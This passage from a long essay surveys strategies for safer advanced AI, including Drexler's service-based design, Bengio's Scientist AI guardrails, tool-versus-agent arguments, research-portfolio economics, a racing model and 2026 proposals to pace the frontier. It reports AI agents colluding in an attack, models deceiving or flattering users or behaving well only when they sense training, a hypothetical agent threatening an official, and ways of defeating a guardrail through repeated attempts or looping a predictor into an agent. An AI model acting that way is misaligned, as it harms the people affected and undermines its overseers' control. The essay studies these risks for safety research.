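A narrow system can still do great harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with software their company used to design medicines. The software normally penalised molecules likely to be toxic. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it generated 40,000 molecules within six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, which would have required chemical skill and materials.

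The same concern applies to tools that design proteins. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design antibodies and other proteins that attach to chosen targets, and many of the designs worked in the laboratory. The system is open source, so its developers can't withdraw it if somebody finds a harmful use. Connecting such tools to a general assistant also makes them easier to use, which removes some of the protection against misuse.

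Developers who choose narrow work for the sake of safety may reduce the danger very little, because others can still build AGI. If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of building AGI in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If one of them switches to protein research, the chance falls only to 61%. A company far ahead of the others would make more difference by stopping, at least until the others caught up. Researchers may also leave a company that stops and continue the work elsewhere, and the company would have less influence over how its former competitors build their systems.

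## Proposals to do without a general agent

A laboratory that gives up AGI for narrower work also gives up much of what people hope to gain from AGI. Some researchers think a laboratory could keep most of those benefits, because the danger comes from a particular combination of properties. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists these as intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the means to act on the world). A chess program has a goal but knows nothing beyond the board, and a completely paralysed person may know a great deal but cannot act on it. A system with all three properties could achieve almost any goal more reliably if nobody could switch it off and it had more money and computers, so it might resist human control whatever its goal was.

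Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed dividing the work among many limited systems. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to build a single system that understands a great deal but has no goals.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that researchers usually imagined advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals, an idea they had borrowed from idealised models of human decision makers. He looked instead at how people produce AI. Engineers choose a task, build a system that does it, and offer it to users. He called such systems services and named his alternative to AGI "Comprehensive AI Services" (CAIS).

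In a wiki entry, Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. These limits apply to the job, so the system can still be extremely intelligent. A translation service might surpass every human translator, which would require detailed knowledge of history, science and engineering, but its job ends when it delivers the text.

General capability would come from services that build other services. In the slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that research and development is a collection of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it, including the work of developing new AI. Eventually people could get a service for any task they needed, although no single service could do everything. Progress could still be fast, and Shah (2019) explains in a summary of the report that automated research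 could lead to an intelligence explosion before anyone built a general agent.

Drexler described the framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so it is both a forecast and a recommendation. The recommendation could be good even if the forecast is wrong.

### Designing a hospital

Suppose that a city wants to build a hospital with 400 beds for at most $800 million. With CAIS, the work might go like this:

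1. A forecasting service estimates how many patients the city will have in twenty years, and officials decide which estimate to use.
2. A design service receives the forecast, a map of the site and 24 hours of computing time. It returns ten designs and stops.
3. Other services check the designs for structural strength, fire safety and running costs. Their developers trained them separately and did not reward them for approving designs. They reject six.
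4. Doctors, nurses and officials choose one of the remaining four.
5. No existing service can predict how infections would spread through this building's ventilation. A service that builds services collects data from other hospitals, trains a new model and tests it on outbreaks that were not in the training data. Engineers decide whether it is good enough to use.
6. Further services order materials and schedule contractors, each with its own budget and deadline.

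A single agent with the goal of opening the hospital by 2030 could do all of this too, but to meet that goal it might also hide a structural defect from an inspector or threaten an official who was slow to issue a permit. If developers score a steel-buying service only on price and delivery, an earlier permit does not raise its score.

The human decisions would take a manageable amount of time. If the project needed 2,000 approvals and each took half an hour, they would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months. But people could not approve each step when a service defends the hospital's computers against an attack that lasts a few seconds.

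Fitting the parts together is harder. Suppose the ventilation passes the infection model's checks, and then an energy-saving service reduces the airflow at night. Both have worked as intended, but patients may fall ill. To prevent this, the city needs a coordinating service that tracks how the parts affect one another and identifies which checks to repeat. Planning can be another limited task, with people approving the result. But a coordinator that runs for years and directs all the other services would closely resemble a general agent. The city would have to limit what the coordinator could do without approval, and officials would be tempted to relax those limits whenever the project fell behind schedule.

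### Services and the products of 2026

Four years after his report, Drexler thought that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected. Companies do sell AI mainly as services. A user gives an assistant a job, and the assistant can use specialised tools such as AlphaFold or divide the work among copies of itself.

However, most of the general capability is now in the model, not in the collection of services. Developers found that one model trained on almost everything could do thousands of jobs, so they had less reason to build a separate system for each. The same model can write a hospital's staff rota and find security flaws in its software, while a service trained only to write rotas could not find the flaws. Companies restrict general models with instructions, permissions and monitoring, but these are less secure than a lack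 of knowledge because a model may find a way around them.

The jobs have also grown, from ones that would take a person minutes to ones that would take many hours. A job of that length is still limited, but it leaves time for thousands of actions that nobody has approved.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a warning for CAIS, because no single agent planned it from the start. Agents that should have been isolated from one another worked together. Bengio and colleagues had warned in 2025 that even narrow agents might collude. Drexler's supporters can reply that these agents were copies of general models, and that services which knew only about steel or ventilation could not have attacked anyone. They are probably right, but companies mostly don't build services that narrow.

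### A system that explains but does not act

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio wrote that people should ask why such incidents happen before deciding how to respond. He and his colleagues blame the way companies train AI. A model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one rewarded for pleasing users may learn to flatter or deceive them.

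Bengio and his colleagues call their alternative Scientist AI. Its world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. They compare the theories to the rules of Go, which fit on a page. Playing Go well takes a large neural network, but the network can learn from games that a computer generates from the rules. Similarly, a short theory could generate large amounts of practice material for the inference machine. So far researchers have tried these methods only on small, specialised problems.

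The system also has to distinguish claims from facts. Suppose a manufacturer states on its website that a drug is safe. A language model learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI would instead record that the manufacturer made this claim, and estimate separately whether the drug is safe. The manufacturer might have made the claim because the drug is safe, or just because it wants to sell the drug. In principle, the system could learn to predict the false statements people make without learning to make false statements itself.

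Scientist AI's training would also ignore the effects of its answers, a property its developers call "consequence invariance". A weather forecaster who earns a commission on umbrellas has a reason to predict rain. By contrast, training would never reward Scientist AI for influencing anyone, because its developers would judge its predictions only against a fixed set of data.

Scientist AI is similar to AIXI without the part that chooses actions. Both consider many theories and favour short ones that fit the data, but Scientist AI only reports probabilities. It could still help researchers by working out which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, and people could then run the experiment.

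### Blocking an action when theories disagree

Bengio and his colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Guaranteed Safe AI also checks actions in advance, but it uses a proof about a stated world model. Scientist AI learns several possible models from data and has to allow for the chance that any of them is right.

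Suppose that an agent wants to install a software update on a hospital's network, and the hospital blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harming a patient. Three theories fit the records:

| Theory | Probability that it is right | Chance of harm if it is right | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The update affects only billing | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| It briefly slows other systems | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
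| It disconnects the drug pumps | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

A system that relied on the most probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.01% and approve the update. Averaging over the theories means adding up the last column, which gives 0.6%. This is sixty times higher but still low enough for approval.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious method. The guardrail multiplies each theory's chance of being right by its estimate of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here that is the theory about the drug pumps, so the estimate is 50% and the guardrail blocks the update. A far-fetched theory doesn't usually have this effect. If a fourth theory predicted certain harm but had only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, its product would be 0.0001%, too small to be chosen.

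The proof is short. Let P be the probability of a theory and h the chance of harm according to it. The cautious theory has the largest product, so

P(true) × h(true) ≤ P(cautious) × h(cautious)

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, so P(true) is at least as large as P(cautious). It follows that h(true) ≤ h(cautious), so the real danger is no greater than the guardrail's estimate. This version of the proof requires the observations to be independent and the true theory to be among those the system considers. It also doesn't establish how much data is enough.

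The method can also be too cautious. Suppose an action's risk is one in ten million under all three ordinary theories. The far-fetched theory then has the largest product, and the guardrail blocks an action that is almost certainly safe. Designers could exclude theories below a certain probability, but the guardrail would then miss a real danger that only an excluded theory predicted.

Blocking an action can also cause harm, for example if the update repairs a flaw that criminals could exploit. A newer version of the guardrail, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, takes this into account. It calculates

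ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

where p is the chance of harm if the system acts and q is the chance if it does not. It blocks the action if the result is above a set limit, such as 1. With p at 0.6%, the result is 1.8 if leaving the software alone carries a risk of 0.1%, so the guardrail blocks the update. If leaving it alone carries a risk of 2%, the result is −1.2 and the guardrail allows it.

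The same reasoning applies to unclear instructions. If a rule against harming patients has several plausible meanings, the guardrail can block an action that would break the rule under at least one of them.

### What LawZero has produced

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported funding of $30 million and a team of more than a dozen researchers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, puts the initial funding at $40 million. It says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

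The main result so far is the 2026 safety case, an argument that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. Suppose a disaster could happen only if the predictor understated the danger in 40 separate answers, and ordinary errors had a 10% chance of causing this in each one. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 40 would be one in 10⁴⁰. A predictor that was trying to cause the disaster could coordinate its answers, but such predictors should be extremely rare among those training could produce. Training never rewards an answer for its effects, so it does not directly select for them.

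The theorem is more general than this example, but it depends on assumptions about training that nobody has tested on a full system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but not how to build it. They measure safety against the best conclusions anyone could draw from the available data, so if the data contain no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, an honest predictor could make the same mistake in all 40 answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents that contain the predictor.

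LawZero has also studied existing language models. Its researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence in a text, then asked it which sentence that was. According to LawZero, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish between two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers sometimes use in training. If a model can detect that it is being trained, it might behave well only then. The result is a reason to worry about current models, but not evidence that Scientist AI works.

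Bengio told The Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. LawZero cannot afford to train a model at the scale the leading companies do, so it hopes to demonstrate the method and persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a larger version. For now, it can adapt an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. This is much cheaper, but such a guardrail could inherit the human drives that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid.

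### Why tools turn into agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build "tool AI", which gives people information and leaves the actions to them. Google Maps, for example, finds the best route but doesn't drive the car.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more useful and more intelligent. They are more useful because they don't have to wait for people. A company whose software trades shares by itself will beat one whose staff approve every trade. Agents are also more useful because most people who ask for a plan want it carried out.

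Agents can learn faster because they choose what to observe. Suppose a researcher wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature at which a material fails within a 1,000-degree range. An agent that chooses each test temperature can halve the range each time, so it needs about ten tests. A system that receives results at random temperatures may need around a thousand. Agents can also decide how long to think about a problem and which of their own methods to improve.

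Events since then mostly support Branwen. Developers first trained language models to predict text, but within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which fed the model's output back to it in a loop so it could pursue a goal. Companies then began to train models to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that companies do this because their customers want it, and argues that training an AI to solve harder problems tends to make it behave more like an agent, even if nobody intends this. According to Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio himself acknowledges that most leading laboratories still favour agents.

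On learning, supporters of tools can reply that Scientist AI could recommend the ten best temperatures one at a time while a person ran each test. This would be somewhat slower, but Scientist AI would need no goal beyond answering the question. Language models also got most of their knowledge by predicting existing text, which requires no actions, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed comparatively little reinforcement learning afterwards. This is some evidence that prediction can supply most of a model's intelligence, but reinforcement learning added much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's skill at solving difficult problems.

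The economic point is harder to answer. A hospital project can wait for approvals, but a company that competes on speed may not be able to. If agents kept causing accidents, some customers might pay more for a tool, but only if they had to bear the cost of the accidents themselves.

### Using a predictor to choose actions

Even if a company sells only a predictor, its customers can make an agent from it. They list some possible actions, ask how likely each is to achieve their goal, carry out the best one, and report the result in the next question. This loop takes very little code and restores the part of AIXI that Scientist AI leaves out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose that a second copy of the system check whether each question or answer is dangerous.

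A persistent agent could defeat such a check by submitting many versions of a harmful plan. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, and its errors are independent, at least one of 10,000 versions will almost certainly pass. If the agent has to stop after three rejections, the chance that one passes is only about 0.3%. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the guardrail's accuracy. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using Scientist AI alongside other, partly independent controls, so that a single mistake doesn't let a harmful action through.

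The predictor might also suggest an agent even if no one asked for one. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that has to find the best plan for achieving a goal with its owner's resources. The most powerful of these may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. A person could reject this plan, but might not recognise it if the tool recommended running a program that did the same thing.

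A predictor can affect the world by answering. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it announces that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there, allowing the bank to survive. Both predictions would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. One solution is to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a similar arrangement, as well as a system that can choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. These restrictions help with some questions, but they make the system less useful for open-ended research.

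### Legal limits on general agents

If competition leads developers to turn tools into agents, governments could restrict that competition. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures are not enough without laws and international treaties. They think agreement would be easier if countries could get most of the benefits of AI without building general agents.

Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, one of LawZero's funders. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes preventing systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and encouraging powerful tools that lack at least one of these. Governments would limit each model to 10²⁷ operations in training and 10²⁰ operations per second when running. Developers of systems that combine all three would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Narrow, weak or passive systems would face lighter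 rules. The liability rule would help with the economic objection, because a company could no longer profit from an agent while leaving others to pay for the damage.

A limit on computing is easier to check than a limit on intelligence, since large data centres are hard to hide. But it becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, after about two years developers could legally build a model that would originally have needed ten times the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would affect smaller companies and universities.

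Autonomy is harder to regulate because a user can add it after the sale. Scientist AI would count as a passive system until somebody ran it in a loop. The law would have to cover users as well as developers, and LawZero or its partners would have to protect the model from theft. Governments would also need to decide how much autonomy to allow. An assistant that works on a program for twelve hours is already fairly autonomous, and millions of people would object to a ban on it.

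A country might also refuse to sign a treaty, or secretly break it, so Bengio and colleagues don't rule out eventually building a superintelligent agent as a defence against one built by somebody else. They hope that Scientist AI could first help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. LawZero is already researching agents that use its predictor.

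## Dividing effort among strategies that may fail

Every strategy for building AGI still has at least one step that nobody knows how to complete. A government or foundation has to choose projects to fund without knowing which, if any, will work. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s, at first in military aircraft projects.

### When parallel research pays

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked when the US Air Force should pay several teams to develop competing designs. He argued that this can save money, even though some designs will never be used, when early estimates are poor and the first stages of work greatly improve them. He published a fuller version of the argument in 1961.

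Suppose that a new aircraft will cost either $60 million or $100 million to finish, with equal probability. A prototype costs $5 million and reveals which. The Air Force can build several prototypes of different designs and finish only the cheapest:

| Prototypes | Cost of prototypes | Expected cost of finishing the cheapest design | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $5 million | $80 million | $85 million |
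| 2 | $10 million | $70 million | $80 million |
| 3 | $15 million | $65 million | $80 million |
| 4 | $20 million | $62.5 million | $82.5 million |

In Nelson's Air Force example, building two or three prototypes is best, but if each cost $15 million, the Air Force should build only one. Nelson therefore recommended parallel work when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, adds that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when success is more valuable and each approach is less likely to succeed.

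AGI clearly meets the first two of Nelson's conditions, but the cost of an informative prototype varies widely. Emulating a fish larva would be informative and would cost about $100 million, compared with tens of billions for a person. A funder who doubts that human emulation will ever work could still reasonably pay for the fish emulation. A half-built CogPrime is a much worse prototype, because Goertzel himself expects to learn little from it.

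### Which option to try first

If the funder can afford only one project at a time, the order matters. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order for a searcher who faces several boxes, each with a prize of unknown value and a fee for opening it. The searcher opens them one by one and keeps the best prize.

She first works out a reservation price for each box, which is the certain prize that she would value exactly as much as the chance to open it. She opens the box with the highest reservation price, and stops when she has found a prize at least as good as the reservation price of every box that remains. If delay doesn't matter, the reservation price z solves

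c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the fee, x is the prize and E means the expected value.

Suppose a cautious project costs $10 million and is equally likely to be worth $100 million or $60 million. A long shot costs $20 million and has a 20% chance of being worth $300 million, but is otherwise worth nothing. The cautious project has the higher expected profit, $70 million compared with $40 million. But its reservation price is only $80 million, since a 50% chance of getting $20 million more than that just covers its $10 million cost. The long shot's reservation price is $200 million, so the funder should try it first. She would want to try it whatever the cautious project produced, and starting with it gives her a 20% chance of not needing the cautious project and saving $10 million. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) describes the same pattern in Weitzman's own example.

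The slides *OPTIMAL SEARCH and ONE-SIDED SEARCH* (2015) give a version of the equation that allows for delay. For a project that either succeeds and is worth V, with probability p, or is worth nothing, it becomes

z = (βpV − c) / (1 − β + βp)

where β is today's value of one dollar received when the project ends. Suppose that success is worth $100 billion, each project costs $2 billion and the interest rate is 5%. A project with a 30% chance of success in 20 years has a reservation price of $12 billion. One with only a 10% chance, but in five years, has a reservation price of $19 billion and should go first. Without the delay, the order would be the other way round.

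Weitzman's formula assumes that the searcher knows the probabilities, that the boxes are independent, and that a closed box stays closed until she opens it, none of which is true of AGI. A funder who tries the long shot first cannot keep language models in reserve, because companies will go on building them. The formula also counts an earlier success as better, which is doubtful if people need the time to make AGI safe.

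### Three routes and a shared cause of failure

Suppose that three routes to AGI have a 30%, a 20% and a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 49.6%

which is far better than relying on the best route alone. But they may all fail for the same reason. Computers might never be powerful enough at an affordable price, or a war might end the funding. If the chance of such a shared failure is 50%, the routes must work 60%, 40% and 20% of the time when it doesn't happen, so that each keeps its original overall chance. The chance that at least one works is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8), or 40.4%.

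| Chance of a shared failure | Chance that at least one route works |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 49.6% |
| 25% | 46.4% |
| 50% | 40.4% |
| 70% | 30.0% |

In the last row the other two routes add nothing, because the best route works whenever the shared failure doesn't happen.

Several companies that all scale up language models provide much less protection against failure than their number suggests. According to *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication of research is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may duplicate too much. They also tend to know about the same options. Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that many of the ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge.

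### When the first success is unsafe

An extra aircraft design can at worst waste money. An extra route to AGI can also produce a dangerous machine before a safer route is ready. To include this, suppose that the routes differ in speed and safety, and that the first one to work settles the outcome:

| Route | Chance that it works | Chance that it is safe if it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 30% | 50% |
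| Medium | 20% | 80% |
| Slow | 10% | 90% |

The medium route matters only if the fast one fails, and the slow route only if both others fail. With independent routes, the results are:

| Routes pursued | Safe AGI | Disaster | No AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium and slow | 23.2% | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| Fast and medium | 26.2% | 17.8% | 56.0% |
| All three | 31.2% | 18.4% | 50.4% |

Adding the fast route to the other two raises the chance of safe AGI by 8 percentage points and the chance of disaster by almost 14. This is worthwhile only if, compared with having no AGI, a disaster would be less than about 0.6 times as bad as safe AGI would be good. Few people who take extinction seriously would accept that. Adding the slow route to the other two is much better, because it raises the chance of safe AGI by 5 points and the chance of disaster by about half a point.

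All these percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out how competition affects safety. Teams that know they are competing may take fewer precautions, so the number of teams can change how safe each route is.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Giving up all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's c − s, so if μ is 2, the range of capability is twice as large as that maximum gain.

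A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

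s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
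| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more enmity raises the chance of disaster. More teams also raise it, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With the importance of capability (μ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

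Information has a more surprising effect, because the danger in this model is always lowest when nobody knows anything. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to this state, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which routes led to it. Companies can now compare themselves with their rivals on public benchmarks within days of a release, which makes the race more dangerous according to the model.

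One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that systems must be somewhat safe to be useful. This seems right for ordinary reliability, since customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files. The objection is less reassuring about faults that appear only when a system is powerful. The model is also weak because it allows only one winner and one all-or-nothing outcome, while companies have so far had several smaller failures and changed their behaviour after some of them.

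Armstrong and colleagues' most useful advice for someone dividing a research budget is to favour approaches in which teams gain little by taking risks. Emulation may be one of these, because a team that skips careful measurement probably gets a model that doesn't work. By contrast, a language-model developer who skips a month of safety tests can release the same product a month earlier.

### Robust decision making

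All the calculations above need probabilities, and people with the same data disagree widely about them. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for such cases, and water managers on the Colorado River have used it to plan for drought. Analysts calculate how each candidate plan would turn out under many models of the future. They look for the conditions in which a plan does badly, change the plan to reduce the damage, and repeat. They prefer a plan that does acceptably under almost all the models to one that does best under the model they think most likely.

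One common measure is regret, the difference between a plan's result and the best result that any plan could have achieved in the same future. Here is an example with invented scores out of 100:

| Plan | Testing finds faults in time | Testing misses a dangerous fault | Language models stop improving | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything on language models | 90 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
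| Everything on proofs and emulation | 30 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Mostly language models, with some money for monitoring, proofs and brain measurements | 80 | 35 | 50 | 10 |

The mixed plan is never the best in the table's first two columns or its last, but it is never far behind. Analysts can also work backwards to find what someone would have to believe to choose differently. If the two bad futures are equally likely, putting all effort into language models has a higher average score than the mixed plan only for someone who is more than 73% confident that testing will find the faults in time. Debating that figure is more useful than debating a full set of probabilities.

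The method still depends on which futures the analysts include. A plan that does acceptably under a thousand models may do terribly in a future that nobody thought of, and AGI research has had several such surprises. Analysts also have to decide what counts as acceptable. A plan that accepts a small risk of extinction in return for large benefits will look robust to some people and reckless to others. The field also has no single planner who could carry out the mixed plan as a whole.

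### Speeding up protective work

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Funders don't need to know the exact dates to do this. Suppose a dangerous system is six years away and a defence against it is eight years away. If funding shortens both times by a quarter, the defence still arrives a year and a half late. If a funder spends only on the defence and cuts its time to five years, it arrives a year early. The verified firewall for power grids that Dalrymple wants is a good candidate for this kind of funding.

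It may be better to improve the leading route than to fund its competitors, as the three routes illustrate. Suppose that safety research raises the fast route's chance of being safe from 50% to 60%. The chance of safe AGI then rises from 31% to 34%, and the chance of disaster falls from 18.4% to 15.4%. Doubling the slow route's chance of working, from 10% to 20%, would instead raise the chance of safe AGI to 36%, but it would also raise the chance of disaster to 18.9%.

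The main objection is that protective and dangerous work are hard to separate. Researchers who worried about safety helped develop methods for training a system from people's judgements of its answers. These methods made language models more obedient but also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which brought in more money for larger models. Eth's nanoscale probes for emulation would also help brain-inspired AI. Better protection can also make companies bolder. For example, a company with good monitoring may give its agents more freedom than it otherwise would.

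These objections are weakest for defences that have little to do with building AI, such as proofs about the software in a water system, and strongest for research on how language models learn. A funder can act on this without anyone's permission, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually needs an agreement.

### Where the money and people go

Effort is heavily skewed towards language models. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than the year before. Some of this is for ordinary cloud services and Amazon's warehouses, but AI data centres are the main reason for the increase.

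Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. If each costs $300,000 a year including equipment, the field spends $150 million a year, or 0.02% of what the four companies planned. ARIA's programme on formal methods has £59 million for about three and a half years. That is roughly $80 million, which the four companies planned to spend every hour. LawZero started with $30–40 million.

The companies are buying equipment to serve paying customers, so these figures don't show that they judged language models to be 5,000 times more promising as a route to AGI. Some of the spending also helps other strategies, because the same data centres can train systems that write proofs or trace neurons. Smaller fields would need to train people before they could use $100 billion.

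Transferring one thousandth of the $725 billion would still pay for about seven emulations of small brains at Schons's price, or nine programmes the size of ARIA's. Nelson's argument supports such spending because it would provide early evidence about routes that are still very uncertain. The companies have little reason to pay for it, since a negative result would earn them nothing and a positive one would also help their competitors. So governments and charities will probably have to fund it.

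### What an extra year or two would buy

A funder can also try to gain time. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He was concerned because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

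Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from such weak models. He thinks there is now plenty to study, so he wants the time to improve trial and measurement, not to let another strategy catch up. A slowdown of a year or two would be long enough for ARIA to finish its programme and for LawZero to demonstrate its first products. It would be too short to emulate even a small brain, which Schons expects to take three to eight years. Even on his optimistic date, the wait for a human emulation would be more than ten times as long as the slowdown.

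*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait and has moved the start of its next training run from November to January at the earliest, while smaller research projects continue.

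Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are the middle values of very wide ranges:

| Waiting period, applied throughout | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
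| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland thinks the later training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though his model probably underestimates the delay a little. A company that continues its research during the wait can use the results when training starts, so it loses much less than six weeks. If Lifland is roughly right, even the legal waiting period would gain less than half of the shorter time Amodei asked for.

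Others consider Amodei's request too small. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) optimistically supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risk very small.

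Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Political support is also doubtful. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown in September and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. The Democrats have since won the midterm elections, which may help regulatory proposals in Congress.

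The companies haven't agreed on a method either. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He gave no figure or date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

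Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Chinchilla's predicted perplexity is about 7, which means its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Inspectors could measure perplexity easily if every company used the same text. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its perplexity, so the agreement's other measurements would have to cover those gains.

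Any agreement also needs a way to catch companies that break it. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do so. In the racing model, publishing proof that a rival is taking precautions would make the agreement easier to keep, but publishing that the rival is only a month behind would give the leader a reason to cut its own precautions.
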